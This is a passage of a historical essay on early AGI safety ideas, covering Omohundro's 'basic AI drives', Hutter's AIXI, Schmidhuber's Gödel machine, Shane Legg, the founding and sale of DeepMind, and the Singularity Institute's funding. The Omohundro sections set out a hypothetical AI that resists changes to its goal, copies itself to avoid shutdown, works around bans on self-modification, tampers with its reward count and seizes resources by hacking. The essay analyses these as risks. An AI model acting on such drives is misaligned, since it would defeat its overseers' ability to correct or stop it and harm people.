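Omohundro posted *The Basic AI Drives* on his website in November 2007. Three months later it appeared in the proceedings of the first AGI conference, which Wang, Goertzel and Stan Franklin edited, so the other AGI builders could easily have read it. Omohundro (2008) used "drive" to mean a tendency that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts it. A drive in this sense need not involve any feeling.

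His standard example was a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible. Each of its drives comes from the same way of making decisions. The robot has a utility function, *U*, which gives every possible outcome a number according to how desirable it is. For each action *a*, it estimates the probability of every outcome *o* and calculates

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

An action's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The robot takes the action with the highest expected utility.

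#### Improving itself

A better chess algorithm helps the robot in every game it plays afterwards, so hardly any other action is worth as much as finding one. But before the robot changes its own code, it has to be sure that it will not accidentally damage its goals, so it also has a reason to study itself in detail.

Omohundro thought engineers would fail if they merely forbade a system to modify itself. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his conference talk in Memphis, he imagined programmers who block the system's access to its own code, or even give it a kind of revulsion at changing itself. A capable system would treat either measure as a problem to solve. It could build a second system without the restriction, or add a new layer of software on top of the old one and improve that instead.

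#### Becoming rational

Many AI systems have no utility function, so Omohundro needed to explain why they would acquire one. He relied on a theorem from economics that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s and later researchers extended. It shows that an agent that doesn't behave as if it were maximising expected utility will, in some situations, lose resources and get nothing in return.

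The simplest such loss comes from circular preferences. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and will pay a dollar for each move to a city it likes better. If it starts in Chicago, it will move to New York, then to Memphis, then back to Chicago. It will have spent three dollars to end up where it started, and it will still be willing to pay for the same trip again.

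Animals make mistakes like this, and evolution corrects only those that reduce their number of offspring. In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro recalled a bird that attacked its own reflection in his family's car bumper every day for a month, because its ancestors had never encountered shiny bumpers. A self-improving AI could look for such weaknesses in advance and remove them. He therefore expected neural networks, theorem provers and every other kind of AI to become much the same kind of rational agent, with explicit goals.

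#### Protecting the goal

Once the robot has a utility function, it has a reason to keep it. Suppose its owner wants to change the function so that the robot also values checkers. If the robot now wins 1,000 games of chess a year and would spend half its time on checkers after the change, it would expect to win only 500. It judges the change by its current utility function, which assigns no value to checkers, so it resists.

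Omohundro applied this reasoning, which Yudkowsky had used in *Creating Friendly AI*, to nearly every goal. He showed that an AI would try to keep its goal, but not that it would succeed, so he did not resolve Goertzel's worry about gradual drift.

Omohundro allowed three exceptions. Someone could write a utility function that rewards the system for changing that function. A system might also delete part of a very large utility function to save storage, if it never expected to need that part. The third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, comes from game theory. A system could make itself value revenge, even when taking revenge would harm it, and show this to its rivals to deter attacks.

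The system also has to protect its way of measuring success. If the chess robot's goal is to maximise its internal count of victories, it can increase the number directly and stop playing. Researchers call this wireheading, after rats that pressed a lever to stimulate their own pleasure centres and ignored food. Omohundro's remedy was to define the goal as winning actual games, which gives the robot a reason not to fake the count. Human happiness is much harder to define this way, as Yudkowsky had argued against Hibbard.

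#### Protecting itself

The robot wins no games after somebody unplugs it. Some made-up numbers show how this affects its decisions. Suppose it expects to win 10,000 games if it keeps running, but there is a 50 per cent chance that its owner will unplug it tonight, before it wins any. If it does nothing, it can expect 5,000 wins. It could instead spend the time it would take to win 100 games on copying itself to another computer, which would cut the chance of a shutdown to 10 per cent. Its expected number of wins is then

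0.9 × (10,000 − 100) = 8,910

so it copies itself. Nobody programmed it to value its own survival, and the decision involves no dislike of its owner.

The same calculation shows how a designer might counteract the drive. If the utility function subtracts 5,000 for making an unauthorised copy, the robot will do nothing, since copying gains it only 3,910. But if it expected to play 100,000 games instead of 10,000, copying would gain it 39,910, and the penalty would no longer be enough. A safeguard that works on one machine can therefore fail on another that has more to gain.

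#### Acquiring resources and using them well

Omohundro identified four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). More of them would help with almost any goal. The chess robot could use extra computers to search more positions, and money to buy them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he pointed out that it could get both by breaking into other people's machines and robbing banks, because nothing in its goal counts against doing so. "You're building a chess machine, and the damn thing wants to build a spaceship," he told the summit. Most resources are in space, so a robot that plans far enough ahead should also want to go there.

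A system can also do more with what it already has, and Omohundro worked out a rule for this. Suppose two programs share an amount of memory *S*. The first takes *t*<sub>1</sub>(*s*) seconds if it has *s* units of memory, and the second takes *t*<sub>2</sub>(*S* − *s*) seconds with the rest. The total time is lowest where its derivative is zero, which gives

*t*<sub>1</sub>′(*s*) = *t*<sub>2</sub>′(*S* − *s*)

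One more unit of memory should save the same amount of time in either program. If it would save more time in the first, the system should move memory there from the second. He called this the resource balance principle and applied it to everything from computer chips to the sizes of the heart and lungs.

Omohundro thought some of the drives would have good effects. Systems might develop fusion power, for instance, and his 2007 talk included a drive towards creativity that could lead to music and poetry. However, he expected the drives together to make a carelessly designed chess robot behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess.

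### Where Omohundro contradicts Hawkins

Hawkins expected trouble only from a machine with fear, ambition or some other emotion copied from the older parts of the brain. None of the steps in Omohundro's argument requires an emotion. Leaving out the old brain removes the human motives for seeking power, but Omohundro's chess robot would still seek power because it helps the robot win at chess. Voss's argument has the same gap, since an AGI with no desire to live for its own sake may still resist a shutdown because it has something left to do.

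Hawkins could reply that an artificial neocortex is only a memory that makes predictions. Omohundro's reasoning doesn't apply to a program that only forecasts the weather, because it isn't trying to achieve anything. But people would want to use such machines for more than forecasts. Montana State University's *Chapter 8*, a set of course notes on Hawkins's book, lists smart cars among the short-term possibilities, and a car has to choose actions that will get it to its destination. Once somebody gives a very capable predictor a lasting goal and the means to pursue it, its lack of emotions is not much protection.

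In 2014 Hawkins made an exception for machines able to copy themselves, which he said would be dangerous. Copying itself to other machines is one of the first things Omohundro expected his chess robot to try. Hawkins seems to have thought of self-replication as a separate ability that engineers could leave out, but a program that can use a computer network may be able to copy itself without engineers adding that ability.

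### Must an AI maximise expected utility?

Omohundro's argument assumes that the system at least roughly maximises expected utility. His theorem supports this assumption less firmly than he suggested. In *AI prediction case study 5*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh separated a weak claim, that an AI of a generic design could develop these drives, from a strong one, that it very probably would. They considered the weak claim nearly certain and thought the strong one needed further assumptions.

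They gave several reasons why an AI might not turn itself into a maximiser. No real machine can calculate the expected utility of every action, so it would get only part of the benefit. The change could also be dangerous from the AI's own point of view, because a maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out. An AI that did not fully understand its own values might leave out something it cared about and lose it for good. A theoretical weakness also does not always do much harm in practice. People waste money on extended warranties, but they rarely keep paying to trade the same things in a circle. Finally, a group of agents might agree not to become ruthlessly rational, so that they could go on cooperating.

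Wang designed NARS on the assumption that it would never have enough time or knowledge to work out the best action, and its derived goals can outlive the ones they came from. Omohundro would have said that a sufficiently capable NARS would detect this and reorganise itself around a fixed goal. Perhaps it would, but it would have to make that decision using the goals and reasoning it had at the time, which might not lead to the change.

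Humans also seem to be a counterexample, since they are intelligent but often avoid improving their reasoning and sometimes give up powerful careers. A commenter on the case study objected that a person who gives up some rationality for pleasure is trading a means for an end, as people do when they spend their savings on a trip to Tahiti. That is a good reply about pleasure, but similar replies could explain any behaviour, because any series of choices can be described as maximising some utility function if the function is allowed to be strange enough. The theorem alone is therefore very little help in predicting what an AI will do. To predict bank robbery, Omohundro must also assume that the AI's goal is fairly simple, concerns the outside world and extends well into the future, since a robot whose goal covers only its next move has little reason to prevent a shutdown tomorrow.

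*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research project at Utrecht University, also criticised the chess example, objecting that a chess program's goals mean nothing outside the positions it searches. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which cannot consider being unplugged, let alone prevent it, because unplugging is not a legal move. Omohundro was describing a machine that understands the world around the board and can act in it. He claims in his abstract that sufficiently advanced systems "of any design" will have these drives, which makes it easy to miss how capable such a machine must be.

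Omohundro's argument is most convincing as a simplified model, which is how the case study recommended using it. Supply and demand curves do not describe any real market exactly, but someone who expects a market to behave differently should be able to explain why. Omohundro likewise put the burden on the builder to explain what in a particular design would prevent the drives. Hawkins's explanation was that his machine would have no emotions, but the weak claim is enough to show that this is inadequate.

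Omohundro had expected people to accept the point and start working on safe designs. Instead, he recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro, 2016), members of some of his audiences stood up, red in the face, and shouted at him. Philosophers were more receptive. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defended a similar claim, called instrumental convergence, along with the thesis that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. That second thesis also counts against Voss's hope that a rational machine would be moral.

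### What Omohundro proposed to do

Omohundro thought it hopeless to stop AI systems from improving themselves, so he wanted to give them good goals from the start. He called this "artificial wisdom", meaning intelligence together with human values such as compassion and respect for other people's rights. He compared the task to writing the US Constitution and wanted people outside technology to help choose the values. By 2013 he was also calling for laws and enforcement to restrain autonomous systems, much as society restrains human sociopaths.

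He did not explain how to write compassion as a utility function. His company's methods could in principle prove that a program met its specification, but that would not help if the specification was wrong, and his own theory implied that a powerful system would then resist correction. At the summit he also chose not to discuss the specifics of the system he was building, so his listeners could not judge whether it avoided the dangers he described. He treated the risk as a reason to design carefully and did not name any result that would make him stop.

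Self-Aware Systems had not produced a self-improving AGI by 2026. In later work, including a 2023 paper with the physicist Max Tegmark, Omohundro proposed controlling powerful AI with software and hardware that come with mathematical proofs of safety.

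## Hutter, Schmidhuber, Legg and the founding of DeepMind

Omohundro's idea of software that proves its own improvements correct had a precedent in Switzerland. At IDSIA, a small AI institute near Lugano, Marcus Hutter developed an equation for an ideal intelligent agent, and Jürgen Schmidhuber designed a program that rewrites itself only when it can prove the change is worth making. Neither man was promising a product, but Shane Legg, who had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, joined them as a doctoral student in 2003 and later helped found DeepMind, the AGI company that Google bought in 2014.

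### AIXI, an ideal agent that nobody can build

In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician, found an ideal way to predict a sequence of 0s and 1s without knowing the rule behind it. His method gives a weight of 2<sup>−*ℓ*</sup> to every computer program that could have produced the sequence so far, where *ℓ* is the program's length in bits. Suppose a button has given a reward on each of its first three presses. A 20-bit program might produce a reward on every press, and a 30-bit program might produce three rewards and then none. Both fit the evidence, but the shorter one gets 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, times the weight. If these were the only candidates, the method would give a fourth reward a probability of about 99.9%.

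Solomonoff's method only predicts. As Legg explained in his thesis, *Machine super intelligence* (2008), that is enough for somebody watching the planets, or for an investor too small to move the stock market, but a chess player's own moves affect what happens next. Hutter added sequential decision theory, the mathematics of choosing a series of actions for the largest total reward, which he traced in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) to John von Neumann and Richard Bellman. He introduced the combined agent, later known as AIXI, in April 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. At step *k*, AIXI chooses its action by this rule:

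*a*ₖ = arg max<sub>*a*ₖ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₖ*r*ₖ</sub> … max<sub>*a*ₘ</sub> Σ<sub>*o*ₘ*r*ₘ</sub> [*r*ₖ + … + *r*ₘ] Σ<sub>*q* : *U*(*q*, *a*₁…*a*ₘ) = *o*₁*r*₁…*o*ₘ*r*ₘ</sub> 2<sup>−*ℓ*(*q*)</sup>

Here *a*, *o* and *r* stand for actions, observations and rewards, and *m* is the last step that counts. The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum covers every program *q* that would produce a given series of observations and rewards when a universal computer *U* runs it with the agent's actions as input. Each program is a possible description of the world and has Solomonoff's weight. The sum leaves out any program that contradicts what the agent has already seen. The square brackets hold the total reward still to come. AIXI averages that total over everything it might observe, assuming it will also choose the best action at every later step, and takes the action with the highest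 average.

In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter (2003) gave what he called strong arguments that no unbiased agent could be more intelligent than AIXI. According to Legg's thesis, Hutter proved that no other agent can do as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. He also proved that universal agents eventually act optimally in any environment where a completely general agent can, though this may take a very long time.

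No computer can carry out the calculation. Some programs run forever without finishing their output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify them all, so anyone adding up the weights would not always know whether to keep waiting for a program. In *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability*, Hutter (2000) therefore designed a version limited to computing time *t* and size *l*. He showed that it was superior to any other agent within the same limits, but its computing time is of the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup>. If *l* is 100 bits, about enough to store a twelve-letter word, 2<sup>*l*</sup> is more than 10<sup>30</sup>.

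AIXI maximises only its reward, a number it receives from outside, so it has the same weakness as Goertzel's design with the PleasureNode. The formula also places the agent outside the world it is learning about, so AIXI cannot properly account for the possibility of somebody dismantling its computer.

### The Gödel machine

AIXI learns about the world, but its own decision rule never changes. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of itself. It starts with axioms describing its hardware, its own code, a utility function to maximise, and whatever its designers know about the environment. While the machine works on its task, a component called the proof searcher looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it would raise expected utility. As soon as it finds both, the machine switches.

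The proof has to show that switching now is better than continuing to search, which might find an even better program later. Schmidhuber concluded that each rewrite is the best possible one by the utility function, and that the machine cannot get stuck on a lesser improvement. In *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007), a short history of the field, he noted that the machine can delete its own proof searcher if it proves that this is worthwhile.

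In theory, this answers Goertzel's worry about goal drift, because small errors do not accumulate over a thousand rewrites if the machine has a valid proof for each one. But the proofs depend on the axioms. If the axioms describe the hardware wrongly, or omit some way an action could hurt people, the machine can prove that a rewrite is useful and still do harm. The designers can also choose any utility function, and the proofs protect a bad goal as well as a good one. A Gödel machine with the goal of producing smiling faces would rewrite itself whenever it could prove that doing so would produce more of them.

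The machine can also replace its own proof checker. Yudkowsky discussed this with Wei Dai, a programmer, on a mailing list in October 2004. Before accepting a new checker, the machine would need some assurance that it approves only true statements. But Kurt Gödel had shown that no consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so the machine cannot get complete assurance even about a checker that uses its existing axioms. Yudkowsky suggested that handling changes to the checker separately from all other changes might save the design. Dai thought this was unnecessary, because the designers could get the same effect by choosing the initial axioms carefully.

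Neither of them had a working Gödel machine to test. A real one might never rewrite itself, because Schmidhuber promised only improvements the machine could prove useful, and proofs about complicated software are very hard to find.

### Legg's measure of intelligence and his doubts about proof

Legg was a New Zealander who had trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, mostly for American AI companies. The notice of his thesis defence, USI's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), lists Hutter as his adviser and Schmidhuber as co-adviser. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter used the mathematics behind AIXI to define how intelligent any agent is:

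Υ(*π*) = Σ<sub>*μ* ∈ *E*</sub> 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*<sub>*μ*</sub><sup>*π*</sup>

The agent is *π*, and *V* is the total reward it can expect in an environment *μ*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *E* contains every environment that a computer could simulate, and *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that can simulate *μ*. An agent scores highly if it does well in many environments, and simpler environments count more. A perfect result adds 1/8 to the score where *K* is 3, but less than 1/1,000 where *K* is 10. Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because *K* is uncomputable. The measure covers only ability, so a machine that earned its rewards by deceiving people could score as highly as an honest one.

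Legg had by then come to doubt that anybody could prove a powerful AI Friendly. In 2006 he had published a result about the limits of such proofs. For any prediction program, someone can write another program that runs the predictor and outputs the opposite of each prediction. The predictor gets every step wrong, even though the program that defeats it is only a few lines longer. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be roughly that complex too. But a version of Gödel's theorem shows that a fixed set of axioms cannot prove that anything is more complex than a certain limit. Some predictors beyond that limit work, but nobody can prove from those axioms that they do.

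Nintil's blog essay *On the possible futility of friendly AI research* cites Legg and doubts that anyone could formally prove a superintelligent system to be friendly everywhere and always. Legg's theorem is narrower. It limits proofs about how much a system can learn, whereas a builder might only need to prove that a system keeps its goal. Still, Yudkowsky's design depended on the AI predicting the consequences of its actions well, so a limit on proofs about prediction is some difficulty for him.

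Legg defended his thesis on 17 June 2008. It was mostly mathematics, but he also asked what super intelligent machines would mean for the world and whether the topic deserved more study. According to Upcoming's notice for one of his talks, *Machine super intelligence* (2009), he won a $10,000 prize from the Canadian Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The prize was large for an organisation with so little money. Within months, Legg was arguing in public that the institute's strategy would probably fail.

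### The argument about racing

Legg and Yudkowsky argued about Friendliness in the autumn of 2008 in the comments under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's account of his change of mind in 2002. Legg began by objecting that a group that solved Friendliness before building anything would probably not be the first to build AGI. Yudkowsky replied that Friendliness was the AGI problem itself with most of the possible solutions ruled out as unstable, rather than a separate job. He had already found several basic problems that looked to him like "automatic killers", and other AGI builders wanted to go ahead without understanding even those.

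Legg replied that this did not change his point. He saw the institute as one small group among many, attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer of the available methods. Most of the AI researchers he talked to thought AGI safety was "nuts", including some who expected superintelligent machines within a few decades. If one of them would otherwise build the first such machine, Legg preferred a machine that would "only probably kill us" to one whose makers had never considered safety. He thought the first powerful AGI was likely to be the one that mattered, so he wanted to make it as safe as possible.

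Yudkowsky denied that a partial solution to the problem would help. He compared the problem to a "sheer blank wall" that stays the same height however little time the climber has, and thought people could not see how high it was until they stopped thinking about their rivals. Vladimir Nesov, a reader who agreed with him, compared last-minute precautions to guessing a 150-bit key. Someone who already knows 100 of the bits has about a million billion possibilities left. Learning ten more bits cuts that to about a thousand billion, which is a huge improvement, but a guess would still almost certainly fail. He accepted that if a plan really had a 1 per cent chance of working and disaster was otherwise almost certain, people should use it. But he objected that AGI builders had no good grounds for claiming even 1 per cent.

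The key analogy is persuasive, but it assumes its conclusion, because people design locks to reject keys that are almost right. Another commenter thought common sense suggested a range of outcomes, some much better than others. Many engineering risks do fall gradually as people take more precautions. Yudkowsky could reply that an AI able to rewrite itself and outwit its makers is unlike a bridge. He could add that a slightly wrong goal might still lead it to kill everyone, but neither side had any evidence about such a machine.

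Some made-up numbers show what the choice turns on. Suppose a careless first AGI would leave humanity a 1 per cent chance of a good outcome, while an AGI built on a finished theory of Friendliness would give it a 90 per cent chance. If *p* is the probability that the careful group finishes first, the chance of a good outcome is

0.9*p* + 0.01(1 − *p*)

With *p* at 2 per cent, this comes to about 2.8 per cent. The group could instead try to get the likely winner to take some precautions. If these raised the winner's odds from 1 per cent to 10 per cent, Legg's strategy would be more than three times as good. The careful group's own strategy would be better only if its chance of finishing first were above about 10 per cent. But if half-measures achieve nothing, the winner's odds stay at 1 per cent, and Yudkowsky's strategy is better even with a 2 per cent chance of winning.

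However, the careful group might not have to win the race. One reader suggested that if it finished its theory at about the time another group finished an AGI, the two groups might be able to combine their work. The relevant probability would then be that of having the theory ready in time, which could be well above 2 per cent. The calculation also omits a drawback of Legg's strategy, which is that people who join a leading project to make it safer may speed it up.

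Yudkowsky's remaining hope was that anyone clever enough to build an AGI would also be clever enough to see the danger and stop. He thought there was a limit to how intelligent a person could be and still make that mistake, though he admitted he was generalising only from his own case. Goertzel, commenting under the same post, was more relaxed. He valued both theory and practical work, and thought that if a practical project such as his own made a breakthrough, people like Yudkowsky would be well placed to advise on what to do next.

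### A portfolio of AGI teams and the Halloween Scenario

In 2009 Legg proposed a way to fund safe AGI on his blog. He wrote that, from the outside, the Singularity Institute seemed to think that only a centrally coordinated effort towards a provably correct system could be safe. He thought this relied on a single, heavily constrained approach and was almost certain to fail. He preferred a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm, backing several promising AGI teams and dropping those that made no progress. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the parent would concentrate on making that team's design as safe as possible.

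This was more practical than anything in the Guidelines, because a funder can withhold money from a careless team. But it postponed most of the safety work until the danger was close. The parent would have to recognise that moment and persuade its most successful team to slow down, just when the team had the best reason to hurry. If Nesov was right, nobody could add safety to a design at that stage anyway.

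On 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk to about 50 people at Birkbeck College in London, which Wood (2009) described two days later in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*. Legg reported that MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of Hutter's agent, had learned noughts and crosses, simple mazes and a version of Pac-Man with no initial knowledge of how to play well. He also said that neuroscientists were quickly working out how the brain learns from rewards, and that when he asked several of them whether they would understand that system well by 2020, they typically answered that they would do so long before then.

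Legg's last slide combined these trends into what he called the Halloween Scenario. By the early 2020s, ordinary desktop computers would perform a million billion operations a second, and researchers would have powerful learning algorithms and a fair understanding of the brain's reward system. Many groups would therefore be building brain-like AGIs, though there would still be no practical theory of Friendly AI. Some would get promising results and gain access to supercomputers a thousand times faster, where an almost human-level system might suddenly become superintelligent.

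Legg was roughly right about supercomputers, which reached that speed in 2022, and right that no such theory would exist. But the leading AI systems of the early 2020s were large language models, which learned mainly from enormous amounts of text, and there was no sudden jump to superintelligence. Wood thought that it would be very hard to shift researchers into Friendly AI, since they worked independently in many countries, and that it would be reckless to assume AGI would take longer. Legg then helped start an AGI company.

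### DeepMind and its first investors

By 2009 Legg was a researcher at the Gatsby Computational Neuroscience Unit at University College London, where he got to know Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer who had become a neuroscientist. They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman. DeepMind was a single company with its own AGI programme, unlike the parent organisation Legg had proposed in 2009.

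DeepMind's first money came through the Singularity Institute's contacts. Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, a biography of Hassabis that Mallaby (2026) wrote with unusual access to him, describes the founders' trip to America to find investors. At the Singularity Summit, the institute's annual conference, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky, who then introduced them both to Peter Thiel, already one of the institute's donors. Shortform's *The Tim Ferriss Show* (2026), a summary of an interview with Mallaby, credits Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's firm Founders Fund, with arguing for the investment when most people considered AI a dead end.

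Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers who built Skype, was another early investor. In May 2011 he discussed the institute on a call with Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the two later edited a transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Tallinn said he knew little about the institute's research. He thought its most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI, which he had first heard about from the institute.

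The institute had thus helped an AGI company raise money without requiring it to solve Friendliness first. Yudkowsky may have thought that somebody would fund such a company sooner or later, and that Legg at least took the danger seriously. If so, his reasoning was close to Legg's in the 2008 argument.

It is less clear what the investors asked for in return. *Create a Direct Friendly AGI Investment Vehicle*, an online discussion from DeepMind's early years, proposes a fund that would back relatively safe AGI designs, with the institute rating their safety. One participant noted that Thiel's group had invested in both DeepMind and Vicarious, another AGI start-up, and that leading figures from both companies had spoken at the Summit. Since Thiel knew about the Friendliness problem, the participant assumed the companies had offered more than just a promise of Friendliness, but admitted this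 was speculation.

### Legg's answers in 2011

In 2011 Legg answered questions about AI risk that the blogger Alexander Kruel was sending to many researchers. He gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster interrupted progress. He ranked AI as his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen close behind.

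NZEdge's *Computers Number One Risk to Humanity Says NZ Scientist* later quoted Legg's remark that human extinction would probably happen eventually and that technology would likely play a part. The remark sounds more alarming alone than in his full answer, which distinguished extinction within a year of human-level AI from extinction at some point in the next million years. For the first, he offered "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and said nobody had a good estimate.

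Legg thought the developers of a human-level machine would probably scale it up well beyond human ability before it began to improve itself. That would give them a chance to look for problems, but it would also make them responsible for much of the rise in ability. He could not say how fast the machine would then improve. It might improve very fast, or each further gain might need so much more computing power that progress almost stopped.

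He still doubted that people could make AI provably friendly before they had built an AGI. He called this a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not yet agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so abstract analysis of its safety would be shaky. He thought they could still usefully study some theoretical questions in the meantime. He also wanted far more money spent on the risk, though he thought the main obstacle was cultural. He feared that by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies and governments might be secretly panicking and starting an arms race.

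He said all this as a founder of a company trying to build an AGI. Unlike Hawkins, he accepted that such a project could end in catastrophe. He also kept raising the subject inside DeepMind, though this did not change the company's plans. In a 2023 profile in TIME, Legg said he often talked to job applicants about how soon AGI might arrive and what risks it posed, to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, recalled that their conversations had made her worry about her children's future.

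### The safety terms of the sale to Google

DeepMind soon needed more money than its first backers would provide. According to *Book review: The Infinity Machine*, Thiel had decided by late 2012 not to invest further because the company had become too expensive and too mainstream. Hindustan Times' *Sir Demis Hassabis* quotes Hassabis, who was tired of justifying the project to investors, as saying, "I'll get a shitload of computers and then I'll solve intelligence." DeepMind and Google began talks in the autumn of 2013, and Google bought the company early the next year for roughly US$500 million.

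The founders asked for safety terms when they sold DeepMind to Google. NZEdge reported at the time that Google had agreed to set up a safety and ethics review board, an unusual condition for a sale. Another condition, according to Huxiu's *DeepMind伦理学家Iason Gabriel* (2026), a profile of a political philosopher at the company, ruled out military use of DeepMind's technology. These terms are better evidence of safety commitment than anything the founders told interviewers, because the founders were making demands of a buyer whose money they needed. But the buyer's own board can do little if the buyer ignores it, and the founders had given up most of their power to object once the sale was complete.

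The ban on military use did not last. Huxiu reports that Google has since agreed to let the US military use its AI for any lawful government purpose. The Wire's *No, the People Who Are Building AI Don't Know What They Are*, another review of Mallaby's book, says every attempt at governance described in the book failed. Its examples include the independent panel that reviewed DeepMind's health work, as well as Hassabis's hope for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the European physics centre.

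Commercial pressure also changed the research. DeepMind had hired the philosopher Iason Gabriel in 2017 to study the ethics of AI before the technology matured. In 2021 his team warned that language models could spread bias and false information and lead users to trust them as they would a person. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google merged its main language-model team into DeepMind and came to depend on DeepMind for its future. Huxiu reports that researchers lost much of their earlier freedom, and that Hassabis described the situation as wartime.

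Hassabis has not claimed that the safeguards worked. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026), a brief summary of an interview, reports that he told Mallaby he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward. It attributes the difficulty of slowing down alone to the race with China. A reader of the 2008 exchange had raised a related objection to Yudkowsky's hope that sufficiently clever people would stop, arguing that such a person might work for an institution that pressed them to serve its values instead of their own.

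## The Singularity Institute from 2005 to 2010 and its funding of OpenCog

About two years before it helped DeepMind find investors, the Singularity Institute was paying programmers to work towards an AGI through OpenCog, an open-source project that grew out of Goertzel's Novamente code. This was an odd project for the institute to fund, because Yudkowsky, its main researcher, says he decided in 2002 that he should not write AGI code until he knew it was safe. But someone else was executive director, the institute still listed building an AI as its purpose on its tax forms, and from 2006 it had money to spend.

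### Emerson, Thiel and the Summits

The executive director was Tyler Emerson, whom the institute appointed in March 2004. According to Timelines, it described his background as nonprofit management, marketing and fundraising, and expected him to build a larger community of supporters. The institute had only about $32,000 at the end of 2004, according to *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), which Brandon Reinhart, a prospective donor, based on its tax forms for 2002 to 2009.

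In February 2005 the Singularity Institute moved from the Atlanta area to the San Francisco Bay Area, which had far more technology investors. The following winter, donors gave enough to claim all of Peter Thiel's $100,000 matching offer, and he joined the board of advisors six days before the fundraiser closed. In 2007 Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra gave $123,000 and Brian Cartmell gave $75,000. These three gifts totalled about ten times the institute's assets at the end of 2004.

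Reinhart expected many small donors and was surprised by how much the institute depended on a few rich ones. It took in more than it spent in every year he examined except 2008, but its reserves would not have covered a full year's costs. Yudkowsky received research grants until 2005. From 2006 he drew a salary, which rose by 20 per cent in 2008.

The institute's best-known activity in these years was the Singularity Summit, which it started with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil. The first took place at Stanford University on 13 May 2006. The next four were in San Francisco, San Jose, New York and San Francisco again. The Summit was free until 2008, when the institute began charging admission and accepting sponsors. The 2007 event cost it $101,577, but the 2010 event made a profit.

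Goertzel, who spoke at several of the Summits, praised the institute for inviting people who strongly disagreed with it. The Summits also brought AGI builders and the institute's staff together. Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, credited four people with organising that Summit, including Emerson and Bruce Klein, Goertzel's partner in the 2006 AGI workshop.

### The 2007 mission and a director of research

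The institute changed the mission on its tax forms in 2007. Until then, its mission had been to create a Friendly, self-improving AI. The new version began "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence" and added the aims of supporting new research and helping to create a research community focused on "Artificial General Intelligence and Safe and Friendly Artificial Intelligence".

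The institute still meant to build an AI, but it could now also support other people's work on AGI. The second quotation treats AGI and Friendly AI as separate subjects, so a project could fall within the mission without having a finished theory of Friendliness. A mission on a tax form is weak evidence of what an organisation believes, since few people read it and its drafter may want to leave room for future plans, but the institute soon did support such a project.

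The Singularity Institute also made Goertzel its director of research, probably in 2007. Timelines gives that year, citing a history page on the institute's website. In an October 2010 essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Goertzel recalled taking the title while the Singularity Institute was helping to fund OpenCog, which would suggest 2008. But the Singularity Institute was already paying OpenCog's developers in January 2008, so it must have agreed to fund them earlier, which is consistent with a 2007 appointment.

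Goertzel had a working team and a large body of code, which the institute had failed to acquire in seven years. Yudkowsky was busy writing a long series of essays on rationality, later known as the Sequences, for Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson had started in November 2006. Yudkowsky finished the series in April 2009. In 2002 he had doubted that Novamente's methods would produce general intelligence. If he still doubted this, he may have considered OpenCog too unpromising to be dangerous, though this is only a guess.

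### A research programme in eight areas

The Singularity Institute's *Research Areas* (2011), which a blogger copied from the institute's website in April 2011, describes an ambitious research programme. The text probably dates from 2007, because it cites papers from 2006, describes Novamente as a proprietary design and does not mention OpenCog. It is unsigned, but it draws on Goertzel's work on how a young AGI might develop and includes several tools and methods that he favoured.

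The programme had two phases. In Phase I, researchers would work on theory, build tools and compare existing AGI designs. In Phase II, designing and engineering an AGI would become the "central focus". Despite Yudkowsky's doubts, his institute was publicly planning to build an AGI after Phase I.

Much of the theory concerned safety. One topic was whether an AGI's goals would stay the same as it rewrote itself. The programme repeated Goertzel's 2002 argument that giving the AGI a further goal of keeping its goals unchanged would not be enough, and proposed looking for the additional conditions. Another topic was decision theory for a system that can choose to radically change its own code, a case the standard theory did little to address. A third was Yudkowsky's Coherent Extrapolated Volition, which he had described only informally. The researchers wanted to state it mathematically and find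 out when a group of people has such a volition, because their beliefs might differ too much for their wishes to converge.

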